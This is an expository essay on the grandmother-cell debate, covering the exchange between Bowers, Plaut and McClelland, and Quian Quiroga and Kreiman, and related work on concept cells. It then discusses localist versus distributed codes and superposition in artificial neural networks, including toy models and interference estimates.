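Researchers use the term "grandmother cell" for different things, so even a complete list of the pictures and words that make a neuron fire might not settle whether it is one. They argued about grandmother cells most fully in the journal *Psychological Review*. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, Bowers (2009) defended the idea, which most neuroscientists and psychologists had rejected. Two pairs of critics responded in 2010, and Bowers replied the same year.

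### The exchange

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, argued against parallel distributed processing (PDP), an approach that models the mind with networks of simple units. He took its core claim to be that the mind and brain use distributed codes. He told Discover that, on this view, a neuron should respond to most or all of the faces in an experiment, so he was struck that researchers could find one that responded to a single face in a hundred. His stated goal was only to show that such recordings are compatible with localist models, not that the brain works that way.

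Localist models are also more complicated than "one unit, one thing". In 1981, James McClelland and David Rumelhart built one such model, the interactive activation model, to explain how people read words. It has a layer of units for the strokes of letters, a layer for letters and a layer with one unit per word. The letters of "blur" strongly activate the unit for "blur" and partly activate the unit for "blue". Bowers used this example to argue that the critical question is what a neuron *codes for*, and that a neuron can respond to several things while coding for only one. Most localist theories also assume that each unit has many copies.

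Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object that these allowances remove the difference an experimenter would look for, because in both kinds of code several units become active for each thing and each unit becomes at least partly active for several things. They add that Bowers never defines "codes for". Their best guess is that he means where a system stores its knowledge about a thing, which in a network is in the strengths of the connections between units. In the interactive activation model, the only record that T-I-M-E spells a word is in the connections between those letters and one word unit. Without that unit, the model no longer recognises "time" but still recognises every other word. In a distributed network, each word depends on the connections of many units, and each of those units contributes to many words.

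The most important point in the exchange is that recordings measure activity, and many units can be active at once whether knowledge is stored in one unit's connections or spread across many. A highly selective neuron therefore does not show that knowledge of a person lies in that neuron's connections. Nor does a neuron's response to two people show that it stores something about both, so the point weakens the critics' use of recordings as much as Bowers's.

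Plaut and McClelland also doubt how selective the neurons are. In a 1992 monkey study by Young and Yamane, one of 850 temporal-lobe neurons responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. A localist would naturally say that the other neurons code for faces the monkeys did not see. But the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces.

Plaut and McClelland then deny that selective neurons would be a problem for PDP. PDP researchers train a network and see how many units become active, rather than deciding the number in advance. In a systematic task, where similar inputs call for similar outputs, many units tend to become active, which helps the network handle new cases. In an unsystematic task, such as recognising words or faces, fewer do, which prevents one item from interfering with another. Bowers had written that if PDP models learned sparse or local codes,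 this would falsify one of the theory's assumptions, but Plaut and McClelland reply that PDP never made that assumption. Their position is reasonable, but it means that hardly any finding about a single neuron could count against PDP. They care more about whether a network and the brain treat the same things as similar. In support, they cite recordings from monkeys in which the patterns of activity for pictures of objects formed clusters like those in trained networks.

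In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) find the terms distributed, localist and grandmother-cell coding hard to apply to real data, because all three seem to lie on the same continuum. They suggest measuring sparseness instead. They also doubt that the whole brain uses one code, since the evidence points to distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) had already rejected the grandmother-cell label for concept cells, based on an estimate that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 things.

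Sparseness cannot replace the older terms, though, because it ignores how the stimuli that activate a neuron are related. A cell that fires to Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow is as sparse as one that fires to Aniston and the Tower of Pisa, because each responds to two stimuli. Plaut and McClelland propose a second scale, *perplexity*, for how unrelated a neuron's preferred stimuli are. A neuron can be both very sparse and very perplexing. In rodents, for example, one hippocampal neuron can fire in completely different places in two very similar environments.

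Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that a neuron responding to only one of U things has a sparseness of 1/U, so a sparseness of 0.2% or more would leave a person with at most 500 things to recognise, which is far too few. This is correct if every neuron has the same sparseness, but Magyar and Collins later found that the hippocampal data do not fit that assumption. They estimated a sparseness of 0.06% for the selective majority of neurons, which would raise the limit to about 1,700 things, and allowing for undetected neurons would raise it further.

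### Toast and tulips

Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that localists cannot say what counts as one thing. A grandmother is an easy case because her grandchild meets the same person repeatedly. But people recognise many objects they meet only once, such as a car passing on the road, a tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table, or the toast Bowers might have eaten on 28 February 2009. Bowers could recognise that piece as toast only because he had eaten other toast.

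A localist could reply that the brain has a unit for toast in general. But toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings. The localist could add units for finer varieties, but some pieces that share a unit would still differ in ways that sometimes matter. The localist could instead give every piece of toast its own unit and let all of them help to recognise the next piece. Knowledge of toast would then depend on many units, which Plaut and McClelland do not consider a localist representation. In a distributed code, similar pieces of toast have patterns that overlap a great deal, and experience can increase or reduce the overlap depending on whether a distinction matters.

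Bowers replied in *More on grandmother cells and the biological implausibility of PDP models of cognition* (2010) that the theory needs a unit for one particular tulip only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a single unit for tulips is enough, and McClelland identifies the flower as a tulip when that unit's activity passes a threshold. How this particular tulip looks could depend on which other neurons are active throughout the visual system.

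This is a good answer to the toast problem, because the finer differences are still available at earlier stages. It also defines what counts as one thing by what the person can identify, so the criterion does not depend on recording from neurons. But it limits the theory a great deal, because only the identification is localist, and everything else the person sees about the tulip depends on a distributed code.

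### One cell and several labels

Suppose a cell fires an average of 20 spikes to pictures of Aniston, six to pictures of her co-star Kudrow and one to anything else. If its spike counts vary at random around these averages (a Poisson distribution), a threshold of 12 spikes separates the two women well. About 2% of the Aniston pictures would fall below it, and about 2% of the Kudrow pictures would reach it.

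Researchers could agree on every number in this recording and still describe the cell differently. Bowers would call it a grandmother cell for Aniston that responds weakly to someone similar. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman would call its responses sparse, and would count it as responding to one person or two depending on whether they set the criterion for a response above or below six spikes. Plaut and McClelland would say that the firing does not settle the question, and Rolls would say that the cell has graded responses and belongs to a distributed code.

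The remaining factual question is whether anything in the brain uses the six spikes. If the cells that receive this neuron's output react only to 12 or more spikes, the response to Kudrow has no effect. If they add its spikes to those of other neurons, the six spikes are part of the evidence that Kudrow is on the screen.

The table gives each side's definition of a grandmother cell and the kind of finding that would count against it. Where the writers name no such finding, the table gives one that follows from their definition.

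| | A grandmother cell is | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers | A neuron, perhaps with copies, that passes a threshold for only one familiar thing or kind of thing | The neurons that respond most to a familiar thing respond as strongly to others |
| Plaut and McClelland | A unit that corresponds one-to-one to a thing, so that its connections store the knowledge of that thing | Removing the unit and its copies also affects other things, or has no effect on this one |
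| Quian Quiroga and Kreiman | A neuron at the extreme end of the sparseness scale, which responds to one concept | The neuron responds to a second concept |
| Rolls | A neuron whose activity alone provides all the information that one thing is present | The neuron has graded responses to many things |

Real cells often fit Bowers's definition less well than the invented cell does. Rey and colleagues found that a unit that responds to two people tends to fire about equally to both. If the cell in the example fired 17 spikes to Kudrow instead of six, even a well-placed threshold would be wrong more than a third of the time. Such units are not grandmother cells by any definition in the table, unless the two people count as one thing.

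Bowers could object that these cells are in the wrong place to test his hypothesis, which is about how people recognise faces, objects and words by sight. He acknowledges that the Aniston cell was in the hippocampus, not the visual cortex. Plaut and McClelland make the same observation to argue that such cells do not support him. The most famous candidate for a grandmother cell is therefore poor evidence both for and against his hypothesis.

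### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

The question of what the theory covers came up again in 2017, when Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported on neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. According to Bowers in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, they showed monkeys human faces and found neurons that each tracked one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space". The combined activity of about 200 of these neurons identified a face. Chang and Tsao concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces, and Quian Quiroga wrote in the same issue of *Cell* that the finding might end the dispute over grandmother cells in the visual cortex.

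Bowers objects that the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures. A grandmother cell theory is about how the brain identifies familiar things, so nobody should expect a monkey to have a cell for a human stranger. Tsao had argued in an interview that a brain cannot contain six billion cells for all the people it might recognise, but Bowers replies that it needs cells only for the people it knows. He says everyone who has taken the idea seriously, including Konorski in 1967, has held this version of it. Bowers, Martin and Gale repeated the complaint in 2019 in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

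He is right that the experiment did not test his hypothesis, but that does not support the hypothesis. A better test would use individuals the monkeys know well, such as their cage-mates, and look for neurons that pass a threshold for only one of them. Rolls cites recordings that come close to this test. They followed single neurons in the inferior temporal cortex over many days and showed no sign of grandmother cells. If the monkeys saw the same pictures throughout, the pictures must have become familiar, but that is not the same as knowing an individual well.

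If grandmother cells represent only familiar things, the brain still needs a distributed code for strangers' faces, as Collins and Jin accept. A localist then has to explain why the brain would add dedicated cells for friends, which Collins and Jin try to do by estimating how much a person remembers about each friend. Thorpe, who also takes grandmother cells seriously, suggests that the areas that send input to the hippocampus contain both kinds of code. A theory with both codes predicts what Chang and Tsao found for strangers, and differs from a purely distributed theory only in what happens as a face becomes familiar.

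Even supporters of the idea disagree about which familiar things can have a grandmother cell. Bowers calls a well-known person a "category". The psychologist Max Coltheart objected in a comment on Bowers's post that a category is a class of things and one's grandmother is a single thing, so a cell for any category, however narrow, cannot be a grandmother cell. Asim Roy, who wrote *An extension of the localist representation theory*, counts cells for animals, cars and houses as grandmother cells. A neuron that responded to every tulip would be a grandmother cell for Roy and Bowers but not for Coltheart.

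### Whether copies count

Critics of grandmother cells often start with the version in which only one neuron responds to a given person. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* gives two reasons against it. An electrode would be very unlikely to find the only Aniston neuron among billions, so finding one suggests that there are many. And if the patient had only one, losing it would erase Aniston from memory. Both arguments are sound, but neither applies to a theory in which many neurons respond to the same person, as in Lettvin's original joke, which had 18,000 mother cells.

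Once the theory allows copies of a grandmother cell, counting neurons cannot refute it. Two million neurons for each familiar thing could be copies or members of a distributed pattern. The way to distinguish these is to test whether the neurons that respond to Aniston also respond to the same other things. Copies should all have roughly the same preferences, such as a strong response to Aniston and a weak one to Kudrow. In a distributed code, the neurons should have different preferences, and their combined activity would identify Aniston because she is the only thing they all respond to.

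Researchers could test whether neurons that respond to the same person are copies of each other by recording several of them and comparing what else they respond to. The response counts from the hippocampus suggest that many are not copies, because most of the responses came from units that responded to more than one picture. But the counts do not rule out a group of true copies alongside these broader neurons.

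### Rolls's case for sparse distributed codes

Rolls argues from recordings in several areas of the monkey brain that objects are represented by sparse distributed codes with graded firing rates, not by grandmother cells. Each neuron fires strongly to a few things, less strongly to more things and hardly at all to many others. The firing rates of these neurons form a smooth, roughly exponential distribution, with low rates the most common. Grandmother cells, he argues, would produce two peaks, one at zero and a tiny one at a high rate.

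He also measures how much information the firing carries. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. One neuron in the inferior temporal cortex provided 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about the three faces it responded to most, and less about the rest. This is clearly unlike a perfectly reliable grandmother cell for one of the faces, which would provide 4.3 bits about that face and 0.07 bits about each of the others.

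The average over many neurons is much weaker evidence. Rolls reports that a single neuron provides about 0.34 bits on average, and that the information grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of faces the neurons can distinguish therefore grows exponentially, whereas a local code would add only one face per neuron. But the perfect grandmother cell would provide 0.29 bits on average, nearly the same as the real neurons. Ten such cells, each for a different one of the 20 faces, would together provide about 2.7 bits, which is also close to proportional. Real neurons and grandmother cells would differ clearly only with a much larger set of faces. Bowers makes a related point, citing the psychologist Mike Page's argument that a grandmother cell theory predicts some of Rolls's main findings.

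Rolls then lists the advantages of a distributed code. Some of them apply only in comparison with a single on-off neuron:

- Combining many neurons reduces the effect of random firing, which is equally true of copies.
- A group of neurons can keep itself active by mutual excitation, which Rolls thinks is how the brain holds something in short-term memory. One neuron cannot do this, but a group of copies could.
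- Receiving neurons can read the code quickly because they do not have to wait for several spikes from one cell. In Rolls's recordings, the first 50 milliseconds of firing contained about 65% of the information about which of 20 faces a monkey saw that was available in 400 milliseconds. Copies could also supply many spikes at once.

Rolls argues that distributed codes generalise better than local ones. He imagines that his grandmother usually wears glasses and one day does not. In a distributed code, most of the neurons for her features are still active, so the input remains a good match for her. He thinks a local code would need a separate cell for each of her possible appearances, with nothing to connect the cells. But this is only true if the grandmother cell receives an all-or-nothing input. A cell that adds up signals from a distributed set of features, as Bowers's threshold version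 can, would lose a little of its input without the glasses and still pass the threshold.

Rolls anticipates this kind of reply. He writes that advocates of localist codes might relax their definition, and that it would be interesting to see how close they come to his own position. A localist code that allows weak responses to similar things, thousands of copies of each cell and a distributed input does come close. The remaining difference is whether the cells are really copies, since in Rolls's theory each neuron has its own profile of responses. He also admits that he cannot exclude grandmother cells among the many neurons that responded to nothing in his experiments, although he has never found one.

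### Two people or one association

A neuron that fires to both Aniston and Kudrow might code for two people or for one thing that connects them. If it fires about equally to both, its response to one cannot be explained as a weak response to someone similar to the other. Any similarity would also have to come from their association rather than their looks.

Since the neuron ignored the rest of the *Friends* cast, a localist would have to say that it codes for something narrower than the series, such as the two actresses together. But if researchers can choose the association after seeing the responses, nothing a neuron did could show that it coded for two things. This is Plaut and McClelland's objection about toast in another form. To avoid it, a localist would have to say what the neuron codes for, and predict some of its responses, before testing it on further pictures.

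Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried recorded neurons before and after patients learned an association. The neuron that came to fire to the Eiffel Tower as well as to the patient's relative cannot have coded for the pair at the start, because the patient had not yet seen them together. It may have changed from a neuron for the relative to a neuron for the pair, or it may have joined a second group of neurons that represents the tower. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. It would help to test whether other neurons for the tower also began to fire to the relative, and whether this neuron still fired to the relative in settings unrelated to Paris.

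Barwich thinks such findings require a different theory. On her account, cells for Aniston and Kudrow belong to a network of learned associations, whereas the idea of grandmother cells came from the view that the visual system builds up objects in stages. She cites a cell that fired to Bill Clinton but not to other US presidents, and so did not represent a category. She also cites an experiment with pictures that blended Clinton's face with George Bush's, in which the responses depended on whom the patient reported seeing, not on how similar the picture was to either man.

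These results count against a purely bottom-up account of how a cell gets its response. They are less of a problem for localist coding, which is a claim about what the response means. Bowers would expect a cell that marks an identification to fire when the patient thinks the picture is of Clinton, and not to fire when the same patient thinks it is of Bush. Associative learning could produce either a dedicated cell or a distributed pattern.

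### A failure that was useful

Barwich argues more generally that grandmother cells are a failed idea and that treating them as one is useful. In her view, the term began as a joke, became a metaphor for a research programme and was never defined precisely enough to test, so the idea failed without being disproved. It served as a placeholder for an explanation that nobody had yet. Hubel and Wiesel, whose work on the visual system had encouraged the idea, wrote that they doubted such a cell existed but had no good alternative.

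She argues that calling the idea a failure makes researchers examine its assumptions and choose between alternatives. One neglected question, for example, is how the brain represents the background against which it recognises an object. She is clear that calling the idea a failure is a method, and does not rule out someone finding a grandmother cell one day.

Barwich also accuses recent defenders of redefining the term whenever new observations do not fit. Her main target is Roy, who replied in a commentary on her article that grandmother cells are not a failed notion. The accusation fits Roy better than Bowers. Roy's definition includes every cell for an abstract category, which makes grandmother cells much easier to find. Bowers's definition is also easier to satisfy than the popular one, but he can point to earlier work that limited the theory to familiar things. His definition still excludes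 a neuron that fires equally to Aniston and Kudrow. Barwich's complaint about vagueness applies to all the defenders, but critics have often chosen the definition that is easiest to reject.

### Questions about words and questions about facts

Several of these disagreements would disappear if everyone agreed on a definition of "grandmother cell". No experiment can show whether a neuron with 18,000 copies qualifies, whether a tulip cell does, or whether weak responses disqualify a neuron. Researchers can report the number of copies, the range of things that activate the cell, and the size of the weak responses without using the label.

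Other questions have answers that do not depend on the label:

- Do the neurons that respond to one familiar person also share their other responses, or does each have its own list?
- Does the brain recruit dedicated cells when a stranger's face becomes familiar, or does it only adjust a distributed pattern?
- Do the receiving cells use a neuron's weak responses, or only the strong ones?
- If a patient lost every neuron that responds strongly to Aniston, would the patient lose anything besides Aniston?

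The last of these comes closest to Plaut and McClelland's question about where knowledge lies, but nobody can try it on a patient. Researchers can make progress on the first two with recordings alone, if they follow many neurons and test with people the subject knows. The third requires knowing what happens in the cells that receive the signal, which the recordings of concept cells do not show.

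## When a network gives a concept its own unit

Recordings show that some neurons are highly selective, but they do not explain why a brain would have such neurons. Theorists have studied how well the cells that read the signal could perform with each kind of code, and what resources each code would require. Researchers have also trained small artificial networks and examined which code the networks learned.

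### Counting concepts and combinations of concepts

If each concept has its own unit, 100 on-off units can represent 100 concepts. If each concept uses five units, the limit is the number of ways to choose five units from 100:

100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

This code is very sensitive to errors. If one of a concept's five units fails to fire, the other four fit 96 different concepts. The code would tolerate errors better if no two concepts shared more than one unit. But each unit could then belong to at most 24 concepts, because those concepts could share no other units and each would need four of the remaining 99. That would limit the code to 100 × 24 / 5 = 480 concepts.

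It is also hard to read when several concepts are active at once. Suppose a receiving cell treats a concept as present whenever all five of its units are on. Two concepts that share no units switch on ten units, which contain 252 different sets of five. All but two of those sets are false. The table shows how many false concepts would appear on average.

| Concepts active at once | 100 concepts, one unit each | 10,000 concepts, five random units each | All 75 million concepts |
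|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 250 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 15,500 |

A better way of reading the units could not fix the failures in the last column, because there are about 1.34 × 10³⁰ ways to choose four of the 75 million concepts and 100 on-off units have only 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible states. If each unit instead represents one concept, the 100 units can represent any combination of their 100 concepts. A distributed code can therefore represent many more concepts than a localist code, but only a few at a time.

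The five units that represent a concept could form an arbitrary label, like the digits of a phone number, or each unit could stand for a property of the thing, as in Barlow's comparison of cells to words. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research from the AI company Anthropic on how networks compute, calls the second kind of code compositional. The code is distributed, because several units together represent the object, but a person can still understand each unit separately.

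### Networks that hold several words at once

Researchers call the ambiguity of blended patterns the *superposition catastrophe*, a term they credit to Christoph von der Malsburg (1986). Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues argued in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that the need to avoid it may explain why some neurons in the cortex are selective. They trained a recurrent network, in which feedback between hidden units can preserve earlier inputs, to keep words in short-term memory. When it had to hold one word at a time, each hidden unit responded to many words. When it had to hold several, some units came to respond to a single letter or word, and the more words the network held at once, the more of these units it had. The University of Bristol's article about the study, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), gives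 the example of separate units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which can all be active together without confusion.

A later study shows that having to hold several words at once is not enough to make a network give each word its own unit. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, trained a recurrent network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine three-letter words in order. There were 1,000 possible words, and the network learned either 30 or 300 of them. They also trained networks on the same words one at a time. In all the networks, they measured every hidden unit's activity for all 1,000 words.

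| Training | Selective hidden units | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | None | 81% |
| 300 words, one at a time | None | 100% |
| 30 words, in lists | None | Almost none |
| 300 words, in lists | 33 of 200 | Nearly as good as for familiar words |

The researchers measured a unit's selectivity for a letter as the smallest gap between its activity for any word with the letter and any word without it. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that a threshold on that unit would separate the two groups of words perfectly. In the last condition, 33 units had scores beyond 0.1 in either direction, four of them because they were less active for their letter. These units covered 23 of the 30 letters. Fourteen units met a stricter criterion of 0.5. The researchers repeated the training five times, and selective units appeared only in this condition.

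Bowers and colleagues explain the difference between training on 30 and 300 words by how easily the network can guess. If the hidden layer stores only which letters have appeared, then after "bat" and "cop" the letters fit eight words, including "cat" and "bop". When the network is trained on 30 of the 1,000 possible words, an average of only 0.17 of the six wrong candidates are in its vocabulary, so choosing the familiar words usually works. With 300 training words, the average is 1.8, and this strategy fails. The strategy also explains why the network trained on 30 words could not repeat new ones.

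The same example also shows a gap in the explanation. Even a perfect unit for every letter would identify only this set of letters, not which of them came from the same word. The network repeated whole lists in order, so it must have kept the words apart in some other way, such as through graded activity or the 167 nonselective hidden units. The simulations therefore show that holding several things at once can produce some selective units, and that a network can combine such units with a distributed code.

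They also concern the cortex. For the hippocampus, where most of the famous concept cells were found, Bowers and colleagues favour a different explanation, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1971. To remember an event after one exposure, the brain must change its synapses quickly, and if memories share many neurons, storing a new one damages the old ones. Selective neurons keep the memories separate.

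### A small network with more features than dimensions

In artificial networks, *superposition* means storing features in overlapping directions, whereas the superposition catastrophe is a failure to read them.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that represents red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. This is superposition, because the network represents three features in two dimensions. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three primary colours are ever present, no two colours share a point.

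Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when training produces such a code. Their network takes a list of feature values *x* and squeezes it into a smaller number of dimensions, then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two directions, so a feature's output includes its own value plus a share of every other active feature that overlaps with it. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a negative *b* also removes small positive errors. Each feature is absent on a chosen share of inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error of each output, weighted by an importance the researchers set for each feature.

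The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the dimension to the first feature and always output the average for the second. Or it can represent the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This second arrangement recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present, but when both are present, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The table gives the average error for each arrangement, without adjustments that training might make to the weights, such as shrinking them.

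| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | Equal importance: first feature alone | Equal importance: shared | Second a tenth as important: first feature alone | Second a tenth as important: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

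Sharing a unit is better when each of two equally important features is present less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important, it must be present less than 16% of the time. Rarity matters because sharing causes errors only when both features are present, which almost never happens with rare features. The best arrangement changes abruptly at these thresholds, and Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp transitions in trained networks.

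The result depends on ReLU, which removes the negative signal that one feature sends to the other's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU decoder can recover nearly all of their variation, but a linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, the network kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest.

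The trained network had two dimensions to represent five features. When the features were always present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

None of these results is about units, because the hidden layer is linear and its coordinates have no special role. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on each hidden unit, which had five hidden units for ten features of decreasing importance:

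| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | What the five hidden units represented |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three units had one feature each, and the other two shared three features |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features, with no unit dedicated to one |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each as a pair of units |

Five units can form ten pairs, so in the last row the network used every pair. Selective and polysemantic units can exist in the same network. The most important features were the last to lose their own unit.

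The results for each setting come from the best of 1,000 trained networks. Elhage and colleagues warn that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network uses it to shift its units into a range where the ReLU has no effect.

In both Bowers's networks and these toy networks, a unit is more likely to represent one thing if the network often has to deal with several things at once. By this reasoning, common and important concepts should get their own units, while the concept of Jennifer Aniston, who is absent from nearly all of a patient's experience, should share units with others. Yet a few hippocampal cells respond very selectively to her. This suggests that other pressures are at work there, such as the need for fast learning that Marr described, or that the hippocampus has enough neurons that concepts don't have to share them.

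### How much overlap costs

The error caused by features sharing dimensions is easy to estimate when their directions are random. Suppose *m* dimensions hold many features, each with a random direction of length 1, and *k* of them are active with a value of 1. A receiving cell reads a feature by measuring the activity along that feature's direction. If the feature is absent, the cell should get 0, but it gets the sum of that direction's overlaps with the *k* active directions.

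Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, explain why each overlap is small. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, and their overlap is typically about 1/√m. The overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and a sum of *k* of them has a typical size of √k × 1/√m. The interference is therefore

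√(k/m)

With 10 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.1. A cell that counts a feature as present when the reading exceeds 0.5 would then make a mistake only if the interference were five times its typical size. If the network has a million features, this happens for about 0.3 of them per input on average. With 40 active features, the typical interference is 0.2, and about 6,000 of the million features would wrongly appear to be present. A thousand dedicated units would have no interference, however many features were active, but could represent only a thousand features.

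Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a more general version for on-off features. With *d* units and *n* features, a network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used can identify the active features with high probability if there are at most on the order of d/log n of them. This assumes that the directions are well spread out and that the active features are chosen at random. If the network must succeed for every possible set of active features, the limit falls to the order of √d, even with the best-spaced directions.

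The difference matters because some sets of features produce large false readings even when typical sets are harmless. With a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the four that overlap most with a given feature would together produce a false reading of about 0.6, whereas 10 random features typically produce 0.1. Real-world features do not occur at random, since actors from the same series tend to appear together, as do a kitchen and a kettle. A network could reduce these false readings by giving features that often occur together directions with little overlap, or by giving some of them their own units.

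*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the limit depends on how the features are read. Recovering every combination of *k* active features in a single linear step requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as *k*². Searching for the smallest set of features that explains the activity requires a number that grows only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Such a search takes many steps, so the next layer of a network or a single receiving neuron may be unable to read features that the search could recover.

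Neurons in the medial temporal lobe seem to be shared among concepts for a different reason from units in the toy networks. The region has about a billion neurons, enough to give each of a million concepts a thousand of its own. But Magyar and Collins estimate that each concept activates nearly three million neurons, so at most about 345 concepts could have separate groups. The groups overlap because each concept uses so many neurons, not because there are more concepts than neurons. This overlap would do little harm, because if responses are independent and ten concepts are active, only about 3% of the neurons for an absent concept would fire. A receiving cell that adds up the activity of thousands of these neurons could easily distinguish 3% from 100%, although no single neuron would be a reliable sign of one concept.

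A network with memory must also keep an item that arrived one moment ago separate from the same item two moments ago. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. They describe *composition interference*, in which several active features add up to a pattern that looks like another feature. This is essentially the superposition catastrophe, spread over time. When inputs were rare and the output passed through a ReLU, the networks packed many stored items into the half of the space where the ReLU turned their output to zero. Bowers's lists contained a word at every step, so they left much less room for this solution. The need to remember is therefore not enough to produce a separate place for each item, because the amount to be remembered at once also matters.

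### Storing a feature and computing with it

The toy networks store features and read them back, but a useful network also has to compute with them, and this can change the best code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports proofs that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more units to compute the answers than to store them.

The network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) had 50 hidden units and had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, about two of which were active at a time. When trained in the usual way, to reduce the average squared error, it computed 50 features well and ignored the others. When trained to reduce the average fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well and used five to seven units for each, so each unit helped represent about 12 features. Every exponent above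 2 that the researchers tried gave the same kind of solution.

Higher powers penalise a few large errors more heavily, so a network can no longer keep its error low by ignoring half the features. Only the measure of error changed, while the rarity of the features, the number of units and the task stayed the same. Researchers therefore cannot predict whether a network's units will be selective just from how many features it has and how rare they are. They also need to know how heavily the error measure penalises missing a feature completely.

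The network is tiny, so the result does not show what happens in large ones. An earlier version of the model seemed to compute in superposition, but other researchers found that its advantage came from a connection that mixed the inputs into the target output. The 2026 version removed that connection.

### Why units might be special

The direction that represents a feature need not line up with a single unit. Suppose two features each activate their own unit, so their patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the patterns to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the next layer's weights rotate too, that layer receives exactly the same information, but both units now respond to both features. Yan and Hayden's recordings could not rule out this alternative to superposition. Elhage and colleagues show that any rotation of the hidden layer in their first toy network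 gives an identical network.

In such a layer, we should not expect even the most important feature to have its own unit. The units become special, or form a *privileged basis*, only if something treats each unit separately, which could happen in several ways.

**A neuron's firing rate cannot be negative.** To represent the −0.71 in the rotated code, the first unit would need a constant background activity of at least 0.71, so that it could signal the second feature by firing less. Many concept cells are almost silent at rest, so they cannot fire much less.

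**Activity uses energy.** Suppose each feature is present 10% of the time. The two units' average total activity is 0.2 in the original code and 0.85 in the rotated code with background activity, more than four times as much. If each feature is present 90% of the time, the totals are 1.8 and 1.98. The original code therefore saves the most activity when features are rare. Rare features tend to share units when units are scarce, but where units are plentiful and spikes use a lot of energy, they may be the best candidates for selective cells.

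This argument depends on both constraints. If units could be negative, a penalty on total squared activity would not distinguish the original code from the rotated one, because rotation leaves that total unchanged.

**A ReLU or a firing threshold acts on one unit at a time.** Rotating the input to a layer of thresholds changes which parts of it they cut off, and so changes what the network computes. When a feature lines up with a unit, the network can apply the threshold to that feature alone. Elhage and colleagues stress that this encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it, because superposition works against it.

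**Neurons have many inputs.** Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2020), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, argue that learning will make single neurons selective if they have enough inputs. In their model, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Learning happens only when it fires, and it turns the neuron's weights towards the stimulus that made it fire:

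1. At the start, with random weights, a neuron responds to several unrelated stimuli. At best, 37% of neurons respond to exactly one.
2. One stimulus comes to dominate, and the weights line up with it.
3. Random stimuli with many components are nearly at right angles to one another, so the other stimuli now produce sums close to zero, and the neuron stops firing to them.

In a simulation with 400 stimuli and 30 inputs per neuron, the median number of stimuli that a neuron responded to fell from 25 to one. The change was sudden and occurred when neurons had between about 15 and 30 inputs. Adding more stimuli raised the number of inputs needed only slightly. A second layer then learned to respond to groups of stimuli that arrived close together in time. In the researchers' musical example, neurons in this layer are meant to fire to one note regardless of the sound wave's phase, a simple form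 of invariance.

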